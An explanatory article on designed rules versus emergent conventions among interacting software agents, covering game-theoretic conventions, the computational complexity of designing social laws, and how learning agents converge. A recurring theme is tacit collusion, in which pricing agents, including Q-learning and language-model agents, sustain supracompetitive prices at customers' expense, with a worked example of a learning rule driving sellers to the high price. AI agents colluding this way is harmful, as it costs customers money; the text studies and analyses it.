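# Designed conventions and emergent norms among interacting AI agents, and which better prevents tacit collusion

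## What conventions, norms and tacit collusion are

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to follow it, though a different pattern could have served as well. Driving on the right is the usual example, since driving on the left works equally well if everyone does it. Software agents face problems of this kind whenever the result of one agent's choice depends on what the others choose, as when delivery robots meet in a corridor or sellers' pricing programs react to one another in an online marketplace. Many of the patterns that form in such settings are useful, but some benefit the agents at the expense of people outside the interaction. The main example is tacit collusion, in which sellers or traders sustain profits above the competitive level without any agreement to do so.

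### Conventions and norms

Most later work on conventions starts from a definition that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do, and there must be a rival regularity that they would prefer on the same condition. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Keeping right on the road is a convention by this definition, but eating and sleeping are not, even though everybody does both, because nobody does them on condition that others do.

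A norm is a shared expectation about how agents ought to act, and people often back it with disapproval or punishment. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) calls a rule a social norm when enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't. A convention needs only the belief that enough others follow it, since following it then serves each person's interest. Norms govern situations in which a person would gain by breaking the rule, such as having to divide a cake equally when nobody is watching.

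The border between conventions and norms is not sharp. Bicchieri notes that a traffic convention can turn into a norm, because a reckless driver endangers other people, who respond with blame as well as surprise. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make the "ought" part of what a convention is. Her point matters for software because a program can follow a pattern without representing any obligation. *Ali Baba and the Thief, Convention Emergence in Games* (2017) simulates agents that copy their most successful neighbour, and it calls what emerges a "convention" because the model leaves out obligation.

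### Two small games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables. The first table shows the payoffs for two robots approaching each other in a corridor. Each cell lists robot A's payoff first and robot B's second. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) uses a coordination game with these payoffs.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
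| A keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If both keep left, a robot that switches sides alone lowers its payoff from 1 to −1, so neither has a reason to switch. The same holds if both keep right. A set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone is a Nash equilibrium, and this game has two in which each robot commits to one side. The payoffs don't favour either one, so the robots need a convention to choose between them. Their choice doesn't affect anyone outside the corridor.

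Suppose instead that two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to produce, and that customers buy 20 − 2*p* units when the lowest price is *p*. This straight-line demand is a scaled-up version of the one in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each seller may charge a high price of 5 or a low price of 2. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split them. The third column of figures shows how much worse off customers are than if they had paid the low price.

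| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| A low, B high | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| A high, B low | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Both high | 25 | 25 | 39 |

A earns more by charging the low price, whatever B does. It earns 32 instead of 25 if B charges the high price, and 16 instead of 0 if B charges the low one. The same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to charge the low price and earn 16, even though each would earn 25 if both charged the high one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed.

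With the customers' column added, cooperation between the sellers is the bad outcome, although people usually tell that story as one about the failure to cooperate. When both sellers charge 5, customers pay 3 more on each of the 10 units they still buy, a loss of 30, and lose another 9 in value on the 6 units they give up. The sellers together gain only 18. Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality, and the sellers have no reason of their own to avoid it.

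A norm can bring about tacit collusion. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, like the one in the corridor, for those who follow it, because they now prefer joint cooperation to taking advantage of the other side. A norm among sellers against undercutting would work the same way. She also warns that many norms are socially harmful and hard to remove once established. Repeated play can have a similar effect even if nobody thinks they ought to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden holds that reciprocity (cooperating as long as the other side does) can emerge as a convention when the same two parties play the dilemma again and again. This broader view of convention drops Lewis's requirement of a coordination problem, so tacit collusion can itself be a convention.

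### Designed rules and emergent ones

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a restriction on the actions open to agents, and a convention as a social law that leaves only one action. A designer can create either by decree. Off-line design means choosing the rules before the agents start to interact, whereas a convention emerges when repeated interactions produce a shared pattern that nobody prescribed. They give several reasons for letting conventions emerge: designers may not know what the agents will be like, conditions may change, and working out a full set of rules may take too much computation. Emergent conventions may also cope better with unforeseen events, while rules fixed beforehand spare the agents the work of coordinating as they go.

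In the corridor, a decree to keep right needs no enforcement once the robots expect each other to obey. In the sellers' game, a rule that both must charge the high price does need enforcement, because each seller gains by breaking it. Shoham and Tennenholtz deal with this by assuming a central authority that guarantees compliance. They then ask which restrictions agents would rationally accept, and one of their tests is whether a restriction raises the payoff that an agent can secure for itself whatever the others do. Without the rule, a seller can secure 16 by charging the low price. A compulsory high price raises this to 25, so the rule passes the test even though it creates a cartel.

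They note that an authority may impose constraints for goals that the agents' payoffs leave out, but their analysis concentrates on constraints that serve the agents. The example shows that designing constraints in advance protects customers only if the designer takes the customers' payoffs into account.

Design and emergence are also the ends of a range. A designer may dictate the action itself, for instance by capping prices, or may only penalize some choices. The designer may also set just the market's format, such as how often sellers can change prices and what they can see of their rivals. Closer to emergence, the designer fixes only how the agents learn. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports that the computer scientist Jason Hartline has proposed a rule of this kind, which would ban every pricing algorithm without a "no-swap-regret" guarantee.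 An algorithm with this guarantee would have done no better, in hindsight, by replacing every use of one price with some other price. Under Hartline's rule, prices would still emerge from the agents' interaction.

### Competitive and monopoly benchmarks

Economists judge whether a price is too high by comparing it with a competitive benchmark, usually the Nash equilibrium of a single round, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. That equilibrium depends on how the firms compete.

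In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices. If their products are identical and their costs equal, each can take the whole market by undercutting the others slightly, so the equilibrium price falls to cost. The sellers in the table stop at 2 only because it is the lowest price they can choose; if they could choose any price, they would go down to 0. In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. A seller that expands its output lowers the price of all its own units, which makes it more cautious about expanding. In the same market, each of two Cournot sellers would offer about 6.7 units and the price would settle near 3.33. A monopolist would charge 5.

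Differentiated products also keep prices above cost, because some customers prefer one seller's version and will pay a little more for it. A price above cost therefore doesn't prove collusion. Many simulations use the market model adopted in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which customers choose among sellers by quality and price, and some buy nothing. With two sellers and a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the joint monopoly price about 1.93, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which puts language models into a four-seller version of this market. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

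Researchers often compress the result into a profit index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index equals 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a joint monopoly. In the four-seller market of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, competitive profit is 0.0815 per firm and monopoly profit is 0.2011, so an average profit of 0.1413 gives an index of 0.5.

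The index measures what sellers gain, which is not the same as what customers lose. It falls when prices drop, but also when they rise so far above the monopoly level that customers stop buying, and it can go below zero in either case. In the two-seller market with free prices, a price of 2 and a price of 8 both bring in a total profit of 32, which scores 0.64 against the monopoly profit of 50, but customers are far worse off at 8. The index can therefore mislead if it is reported without prices.

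### Agents that learn and agents that read

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's price or quantity without a person approving each change. Much of the simulation research uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. A situation might be the pair of prices from the previous round. In the two-price market that makes four situations with two actions each, so the agent keeps a table of eight estimates. After every round it corrects one of them:

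new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. Because of δ, the estimated value of a price cut comes to include the effect of the rival's later response as well as the immediate gain. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Calvano and colleagues point out that learning is slow, taking hundreds of thousands of rounds in their simulations, because the agent updates only one entry at a time. They also note that when the rival is learning too, the environment keeps changing, so theory gives no general guarantee that the agents will settle on stable strategies. It is uncertain how far the results apply to real sellers, since Bichler and colleagues see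 little evidence that firms commonly price with Q-learning.

An LLM agent uses a large language model to choose its prices. The model receives a written description of the market, including past prices and profits, and replies with the next price. It does not have to learn about the market from scratch because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about business. The wording of its instructions can also change its behavior, so that wording is another thing a designer can fix in advance.

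### When a high price is collusion

Tacit collusion is anti-competitive coordination that needs no explicit agreement, according to a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Bichler and colleagues quote. Each firm decides for itself, but recognises that its profits depend on the others. This is generally legal in the United States. In a 1993 judgment that an OECD document cites, the Supreme Court called the process "not in itself unlawful".

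Many economists require more than high prices to call something collusion. Calvano and colleagues also require a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it unprofitable for a seller to cut its price. They cite Waltman and Kaymak (2008), who found that Q-learning agents in Cournot markets restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was larger among agents with no memory and no concern for the future, which could not have punished anyone. Those agents may simply have failed to learn what was in their interest. This stricter test can be hard to meet. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found learned punishments that made a one-period price change unprofitable in 36% of simulations.

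Other researchers think this definition is too narrow. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that two pricing strategies can be in equilibrium at close to monopoly prices even though neither encodes a threat, and they suggest widening the definition to cover such cases. Hartline disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that collusion "is a two-way thing" and that a single seller must be able to opt out of it. The choice of definition affects remedies, because a rule against punishment does not prevent high prices that have another cause.

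It was also unclear how common any of this was outside simulations when the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) reviewed the subject and found few known cases. The evidence has to show whether, with the same agents in the same market, prices end up closer to the competitive benchmark when somebody fixes a rule, penalty, market format or learning method beforehand, or when the agents' conduct forms through repeated interaction alone.

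## What theory says about designing conventions in advance

The theory of off-line design grew out of robotics, where designers want to prevent collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe a plan to put about 100 mobile robots into a new building at Stanford and let members of the department program them individually. One programmer could hardly control them all, and every new robot would mean reprogramming the rest. If everyone programmed freely, the robots would have to negotiate or call a central controller at each conflict, and there could be too many conflicts for that. Shoham and Tennenholtz adopt a compromise that Moses and Tennenholtz had proposed earlier. The designer fixes some rules in advance, and every programmer obeys them and decides the rest individually.

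### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

Their test case is an *n*-by-*n* grid, which could stand for the aisles of a warehouse. Robots move one cell per time step and collide if they occupy the same cell. At random times, a robot receives a target cell to visit. The designer wants a law that prevents collisions and still lets every robot reach its targets reasonably fast.

Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense each other. They must all follow the same closed route through every cell of the grid, advancing one cell per step, so the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide. But on a 100 by 100 grid the route has 10,000 cells, and a robot whose target is the cell directly behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. This law is a convention in the strict sense, because it leaves a robot only one action in each cell.

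Traffic Law 2 requires robots that can detect others in neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, and at each crossing the robot that arrived first goes first. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its target, where it follows a prescribed sequence of waits and moves. A robot that could reach its target in *t* steps on an empty grid can reach it under this law in *t* + 2*n* steps, plus terms that become negligible as the grid grows. A target 100 steps away on the 100 by 100 grid takes about 300 steps to reach. The guarantee covers only on the order of the square root of *n* robots, or about 10 here.

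Much of that delay is a deliberate wait inside the block, during which the robot can switch off its engine. Starting from rest takes *c* times as much time and energy as an ordinary move, so robots save energy by waiting once for a long time. If speed matters more, Law 3 removes the wait and cuts the time to about *c* × *t*, or 150 steps in the example if *c* is 1.5. Law 4 adds lanes for different speeds.

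Law 5 is for crowded grids and again requires no sensing. The robots start in the bottom row and then drive laps. Each lap begins near the bottom right corner. The robot takes any shortest path to the top left corner, staying out of the top row until the end, then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. A lap takes just under 4*n* steps and can pass through any cell, which gives a bound of 400 steps on the 100 by 100 grid. The robots don't collide because a shortest path leads only left or up, so a robot that set out earlier is always farther along. The law is less convenient for a robot with several targets, which may need more than one lap to visit them.

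| Traffic law | Number of robots | Must robots detect neighbours? | Steps to a target | On a 100 by 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below *n* | no | on the order of *n*² | up to 9,999 |
| 2 | about √*n* | yes | *t* + 2*n*, plus smaller terms | about 300 if *t* = 100 |
| 3 | about √*n* | yes | about *c* × *t* | about 150 if *t* = 100 and *c* = 1.5 |
| 5 | below *n* | no | 4*n* | 400 |

Laws 1 and 5 both work for robots that sense nothing, but Law 5 is about 25 times faster in the worst case. Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out all these laws by hand, using what they knew about grids.

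### The general problem

They then ask whether a computer could find good laws given only a description of the agents. In their model, an agent is always in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action in each. A constraint forbids an action in every state where a given condition holds. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action.

The result of an action also depends on what the other agents do, so the model gives a set of possible next states instead of a single one. A stricter law can shrink this set but never enlarge it. For example, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or crash. If traffic rules require oncoming cars to wait, only the completed turn is possible.

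The designer marks certain states as focal, meaning that agents may need to get from any one of them to any other. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in one always has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach the other as long as the other agents also obey the law. The Useful Social Law Problem is to find a useful law or report that none exists. Each new prohibition makes other agents more predictable but also limits the agent's own options. For example, a law that forbade all movement would prevent collisions but also keep agents from reaching their destinations.

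### Why the search can be intractable

The most obvious method is to try every law. With 10 states and 5 actions in each, a law consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁵⁰ candidate laws, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 13 days. With 20 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the same computer would need about 40 trillion years.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the Useful Social Law Problem is NP-complete, which gives a reason to doubt that there is a shortcut for finding useful laws. The huge number of candidate laws doesn't by itself prove that the problem is hard. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route through a city without trying every route.

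The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

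Shoham and Tennenholtz start their proof from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. One condition might be "*x* or *y* or not *z*". They turn any such list into a problem about laws. An agent has to pass through a row of states, one for each condition, and for each variable it has two actions, such as "*x*" and "not *x*". In the state for the condition above, the actions "*x*", "*y*" and "not *z*" each move the agent forward, but only if the law forbids the opposite action.

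No law can make both "*x*" and "not *x*" effective, because each works only if the law forbids the other. A law that lets the agent reach the last state therefore corresponds to a consistent choice of true and false values that satisfies every condition. If a computer could always find useful laws quickly, it could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Special cases that are easier

Shoham and Tennenholtz also looked for conditions that make the search manageable. Let *n* now stand for the number of states. In the bounded version of the problem, the number of transitions that can change any one state grows only with the logarithm of *n*. This version is still NP-complete, but it becomes solvable in polynomial time if three restrictions hold together:

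1. The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
2. Between any two focal states, some legal plan always passes through the same sequence of states.
3. Between any two focal states, some legal plan takes at most on the order of log *n* / log log *n* steps.

If any one of the three fails to hold, and nothing replaces it, the problem is NP-complete again.

The restrictions keep the number of possible paths small enough to search. With 65,536 states, for example, log *n* (to base 2) is 16 and log log *n* is 4. If we ignore constant factors, an agent has 16 options per step and its plans last 4 steps. That gives 16⁴ = 65,536 possible paths, as many as there are states, and a computer can check them all. The third restriction is demanding, however, because four moves is a short plan for an agent with that many states. Shoham and Tennenholtz expect the restrictions to be reasonable in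 some applications but don't say how often.

They found a second easy case that may be closer to how engineers build machines. A robot's state usually consists of separate parts, such as its location, orientation and arm position. If there are about log *n* parts, each with a fixed number of settings, and the change in each part depends on only a few laws, then finding a useful law takes polynomial time.

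The hardness result rules out only a fast method that works for every possible system (assuming that no NP-complete problem can be solved quickly), so designing conventions for a particular system may still be easy. Designers often have to solve the problem only once, before the agents start, and can spend a long time on it. For this reason Shoham and Tennenholtz call the result "not entirely negative". They add that nobody has to simulate every driver's route to see that keeping right is useful. But if the system changes, as when sellers enter or leave a market or update their software, the designer may have to repeat the work.

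### Fewer, simpler and cheaper restrictions

A system may have many useful laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes two criteria for choosing among them, minimality and simplicity. A law is minimal if no other useful law imposes only some of its restrictions. Minimal laws leave agents room to adapt when their goals or surroundings change. A law is simpler than another if it requires agents to distinguish fewer situations. A traffic rule that permits overtaking when the opposite lane is free depends on drivers seeing oncoming cars, so at night a complete ban may be better, although it is more restrictive.

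Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that both criteria lead to NP-hard problems. One is deciding whether a law remains useful after the designer lifts a single prohibition. The other is deciding whether there is a useful law of the simplest kind, which permits an agent the same actions in every state. But Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also give a polynomial-time method for agents that already have fixed plans. It goes through the plans step by step and forbids only those actions that would keep another agent from following its plan.

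In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) start from a list of prohibited outcomes and leave out the agents' payoffs. In their example, three factories each have to dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law could give each factory its own day by banning it from the other two, which takes six bans, but three are enough if the law bans a different factory each day. In a market, sellers may use the freedom that such a minimal law leaves them to raise prices, unless harm to customers is among the prohibited outcomes.

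Shi and Naumov call a law useful if it bans at least one action from every combination that leads to a prohibited outcome. It is easy to check whether a law is useful. It is also easy to find a useful law, because a designer can assign each agent one action so that the combination avoids the harm. Finding the useful law with the fewest bans is NP-hard, even when the agents act only once. A fast method can find a useful law whose number of bans is at most the minimum multiplied by the number of agents, so at most three times the minimum for three factories. If a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better factor.

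The two sellers from the first section are an even easier case. To prevent both from charging the high price of 5, the designer only has to ban one of them from charging it, because the cheaper seller then serves every customer at 2. A price cap for a hundred sellers is just as easy to write. For simple rules like these, the main obstacles to preventing collusion are knowing which price is competitive and making sure that sellers obey, rather than computation.

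Shi and Naumov also study weaker laws, which they call gap-free. Under such a law the harm may still occur, but if it does, at least one agent is responsible, either for breaking the law or for failing to take an action that would certainly have prevented the harm. For the factories, it is enough to ban *a* from dumping on the first day, because *b* and *c* can then each always save the fish by dumping on that day. In the sellers' market even an empty law is gap-free, since each seller could prevent the joint high price by charging 2. We can then tell whom to blame for high prices, but the sellers still have no reason to lower them.

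Restrictions also differ in their cost to the agents and to the authority that enforces them. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) describes a junction where one vehicle travels north and south and another east and west. A law that works like a traffic light stops them in turn. If the first vehicle is an ambulance, stopping it for one step might cost 100, while stopping the other costs 1.

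The designer can limit the cost of any single step without making the search harder in the worst case, although the search was already extremely demanding. The average cost, however, may have no exact minimum among rules with finite memory. Suppose the law must prevent all crashes and still let both vehicles cross again and again. If it stops the ambulance in one step out of 100, the average cost is 1.99 per step, and if it does so in one step out of 10,000, the average is about 1.01. Stopping the ambulance more rarely always lowers the average, but it never reaches 1. Alechina and colleagues show that a computer can still find rules within any chosen distance of the optimum for a restricted class of objectives.

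### Rules with memory

The laws in the 1995 model have no memory, so they always forbid the same actions in the same state, whereas a traffic light changes what it forbids while the situation on the road stays the same. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that some objectives cannot be achieved without memory. In their example, one producer can serve one customer at a time, and two customers keep asking for the same product.

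When both customers are waiting, a memoryless law can forbid the producer to serve the first, forbid it to serve the second, or forbid neither. If it forbids serving one of them, that customer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may serve the first customer every time, so the second has no guarantee of being served. A rule that keeps track of whose turn it is solves the problem.

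This flexibility makes the design problem harder. Huang and colleagues prove that finding a rule with memory is EXPTIME-complete, and the rule may need an exponential number of internal states. EXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time solution, whereas this is only strongly suspected for NP-complete problems.

By contrast, making a law's conditions more expressive need not make the law harder to find. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for describing what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. A law with ATL conditions could forbid an action whenever some group could force a crash. Finding such a law is NP-complete, as it is for laws with ordinary conditions.

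Among pricing rules, a price cap needs no memory because it concerns only the current price, but a ban on punishing rivals for price cuts does. The same low price may be a punishment after a rival's cut and ordinary competition at other times.

Agents that join later also have to find out which rules apply. Huang and colleagues distinguish whether a newcomer is certain to recognize the rules eventually, however it behaves, from whether it could do so by choosing its actions cleverly. A computer can decide the first question in polynomial time, but the second is PSPACE-complete (at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder). A rule that is easy for its designer to state can therefore be hard for a newcomer to infer.

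### Laws that agents have no reason to break

The 1995 theorems assume that every agent obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz leave disobedience as an open question. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, studies it for two cautious agents. Each judges an action by the worst payoff it could bring while the other agent obeys the law. A law is stable if neither agent can raise this guaranteed payoff by breaking it and if all the actions the law permits an agent guarantee it the same payoff.

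By this test, a rule that both sellers must charge the low price is stable in a single round, since a seller that breaks it by charging 5 sells nothing. A rule that both must charge the high price is unstable, because each seller gains by undercutting the other. Designed rules that protect customers therefore need less enforcement in this market than a cartel's rules. This advantage is less certain when sellers meet repeatedly, because a seller that undercuts today may lose profit later.

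Tennenholtz also shows that a law can be stable where no single convention is, because it leaves agents some choice. For example, two investors might have four options, *A* to *D*, and both earn a reasonable return as long as they stick to *A* and *B*. If a convention tells the first investor to choose *A*, the second can gain at the first one's expense by choosing *D*. If it prescribes *B*, the second can do the same with *C*. A law that only forbids *C* and *D* removes this incentive, because the second investor no longer knows whether the first will choose *A* or *B*, and *C* does badly against *A*, as *D* does against *B*.

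Some games have no stable law. Finding one when it exists is NP-complete in general, though it takes polynomial time if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. A computer can easily find stable conventions by checking each pair of actions. The designer also needs to know the agents' payoffs, which for real sellers depend on private information such as costs.

### Writing rules while the system runs

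Off-line design needs a description of the agents before they start, which is often unavailable. Designers can instead fix a procedure in advance for producing rules while the agents are running. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several such methods. IRON, developed by Morales and colleagues, generates rules during operation and is meant to keep only effective and necessary ones, so that the agents are not over-regulated. It also merges specific rules into more general ones to keep the set compact. Riad and Golpayegani's method weighs the system's objectives against the agents' when they conflict, and a third approach creates rules at the agents' request.

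These methods avoid having to plan for every situation, but learning rules from behaviour can be hard too. According to the same review, finding a single conditional rule that correctly separates acceptable from unacceptable records of behaviour is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change that makes an existing rule do this. These methods also need a way to recognize that something has gone wrong. This is easy for robots, because a collision is visible. It is harder for pricing, because a high price doesn't prove collusion, and a method that reacted to price alone could forbid harmless conduct.

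Another way to draft rules is to use a language model. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for turning a management goal into one rule for a society of simulated agents. The model must specify a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a way to enforce the rule and a way to appeal. The prompt also lists what agents can do and observe, and which kinds of evidence are available, so that the rule refers to things that exist in the simulation.

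A well-written draft law may not work, but in the 1995 model a computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time even when finding one is hard. A language model could therefore propose laws and a separate program could reject those that fail. The check depends on an accurate description of the agents, which a regulator may not have if competing firms write the software. For designers without such a description, Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested that the agents might settle on a law themselves by trial and error.

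## What theory says about conventions that emerge

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested that suggestion in a 1997 model. A population of *n* agents plays a two-player game such as the corridor game, in which each player gets 1 if both keep to the same side and −1 otherwise. In each round, two randomly chosen agents play once. Each agent can then change its action for next time. A convention has emerged when all the agents choose the same action.

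### Learning from one's own payoffs

Shoham and Tennenholtz require the rule by which agents change their actions to be local, meaning that each agent uses only its own past actions and payoffs. The rule also must not refer to particular agents or actions by name. Without this second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a designer could program every agent to keep right.

Designers can't always set a convention in advance. In one example, robots have worked in a factory for five years when a new job requires them to use one of two attachments, which came out only three years ago. Either attachment will do, but robots that use different ones have great difficulty joining their parts. The original designer could not have told the robots which attachment to use, but could have told them how to learn from experience.

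The rule Shoham and Tennenholtz study most is called highest cumulative reward. An agent adds up the reward it got from each action over a fixed number of recent rounds and switches if the other action has the higher total. The table follows one robot through four meetings, starting with an empty memory.

| Meeting | Robot keeps | Other robot keeps | Payoff | Total for left | Total for right | Next choice |
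|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | −1 | −1 | 0 | right |
| 2 | right | left | −1 | −1 | −1 | right (tie) |
| 3 | right | left | −1 | −1 | −2 | left |
| 4 | left | left | 1 | 0 | −2 | left |

In this game, the rule amounts to following the majority, because the total for left minus the total for right always equals the number of left-keepers the robot has met minus the number of right-keepers. After four meetings, the robot has met three left-keepers and one right-keeper, so its total for left is 2 higher than its total for right.

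### The convergence theorem

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a population using this rule eventually reaches a convention under these assumptions:

1. Every pair of agents is equally likely to meet, and all agents use the rule. They may start with any actions.
2. There are more than four agents, and each one's memory covers more rounds than there are agents. The memory is also much larger than any payoff.
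3. The game is symmetric and has two actions, and no payoff is zero. Agents earn a positive payoff from matching on at least one action, and if they do so on both, the two payoffs are equal. In a mismatch at least one agent loses.

The probability that a convention has emerged then approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Once the agents reach a convention, they never leave it, and each earns at least as much as it could have guaranteed itself regardless of what the others did.

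The proof describes a lucky sequence of meetings. Suppose the same two left-keepers meet again and again until all the other robots' memories are empty. One of the pair then meets a right-keeper, which loses 1 and switches to left because its total for left is still 0. The pair meets again, one of them meets another robot, and so on until every robot keeps left. This sequence is very unlikely, but it is possible from any starting point, so it will happen if the agents play long enough. The waiting time in the proof grows exponentially, so the theorem is a poor guide to how long agents need in practice.

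The theorem also covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gains 3 while the cooperator loses 3. The population ends up cooperating, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium. Two defectors who meet both lose and tend to switch. Once everyone cooperates, no agent suffers a loss that would prompt it to try defecting, so none discovers that defecting earns more.

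That is good for the agents but could be bad for customers. If each seller in the two-price example from the first section also has a fixed cost of 20 per round, two sellers that both charge the low price lose 4 each, and two that both charge the high price earn 5 each. If one undercuts the other, it earns 12 and the other loses 20. This game meets the theorem's conditions, so if a large group of sellers met in random pairs and followed the rule, they would eventually all charge the high price.

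Without the fixed cost, no payoff would be negative and the sellers would never change their prices. The rule therefore depends heavily on what counts as a loss. Shoham and Tennenholtz expect some readers to object to this, and suggest that agents could compare payoffs with their past average instead of zero.

### How long a convention takes to form

A convention cannot form until nearly every agent has met another, since an agent keeps its starting action until its first meeting. Shoham and Tennenholtz use this fact to prove that, under any local rule, if *n* agents start with random actions, the number of meetings needed grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. The logarithm arises because random meetings increasingly involve agents that have already met someone, so the last few agents wait a long time for their first meeting.

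For 100 agents, *n* log *n* is about 460 meetings if we ignore constants. The proof gives about half that, because each meeting involves two agents. For 1,000 agents the figure is about 6,900, which raises the number of meetings per agent only from 9 to 14. This is a small burden compared with the NP-complete search for a useful law. But a designer can do that search before the agents start, whereas agents that develop their own convention are already working and lose something with each mismatch.

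Shoham and Tennenholtz then simulated 100 agents in the corridor game, running 4,000 trials of 800 meetings each. An agent took part in an average of 16 meetings per trial. When agents remembered everything, more than 85% of them agreed on a side by the end of the trial in 3,010 of the 4,000 trials. When agents cleared their memory each time they switched sides, this happened in 3,298 trials.

Forgetting helps because old experiences describe a population that has since changed. In a population of *n* agents, the best results came from agents that remembered the last 2*n* to 3*n* rounds. Very short memories worked badly because they gave agents too little information. With a memory of 3*n* rounds, all the agents reached a convention in fewer than 3*n* log *n* meetings, or about 1,380 for 100 agents. This is within a constant factor of the lower bound, so no local rule could do much better.

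Agents also did worse if they reconsidered their action less often. Delay never helped, although Shoham and Tennenholtz had thought that some might help by preventing hasty changes. Having more options slowed the agents only a little. The number of possible conventions had to more than quadruple before the number of successful trials fell by half.

The same rule was so slow in the prisoner's dilemma that Shoham and Tennenholtz call it useless for most practical purposes. The sellers with the fixed cost might therefore take a very long time to reach the high price. Theory does not explain why the rule's speed differs between the two games. Shoham and Tennenholtz hoped for general results about the rule, but found that the details of each game mattered too much.

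### Which convention wins

In the corridor, the two sides are equally good, and chance decides between them. But often one option has a higher payoff or is safer, and economists have studied which one then prevails. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to what they know of others' past choices but occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one convention. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion for a population in which successful strategies spread and random changes continue.

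A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. One finds such a convention by counting how many mistakes it takes to leave each convention.

Suppose 16 agents choose between *A* and *B*. Two agents earn 10 each if both choose *A*, 6 each if both choose *B*, and nothing if they choose differently. In each round, every agent picks the best reply to the whole group's choices in the previous round. If everyone plays *B*, six agents must choose *A* by mistake in the same round before *A* earns as much as *B*. With fewer mistakes, everyone returns to *B*. The group needs ten simultaneous mistakes to leave *A*.

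If each agent errs 1% of the time, ten mistakes at once are about 100 million times rarer than six. The group therefore spends nearly all its time at *A* in the long run. But six mistakes at once happen only about once in 140 million rounds, so a group that starts at *B* may stay there for as long as anyone observes it. Over shorter periods, the group's history can matter more than which convention is more stable.

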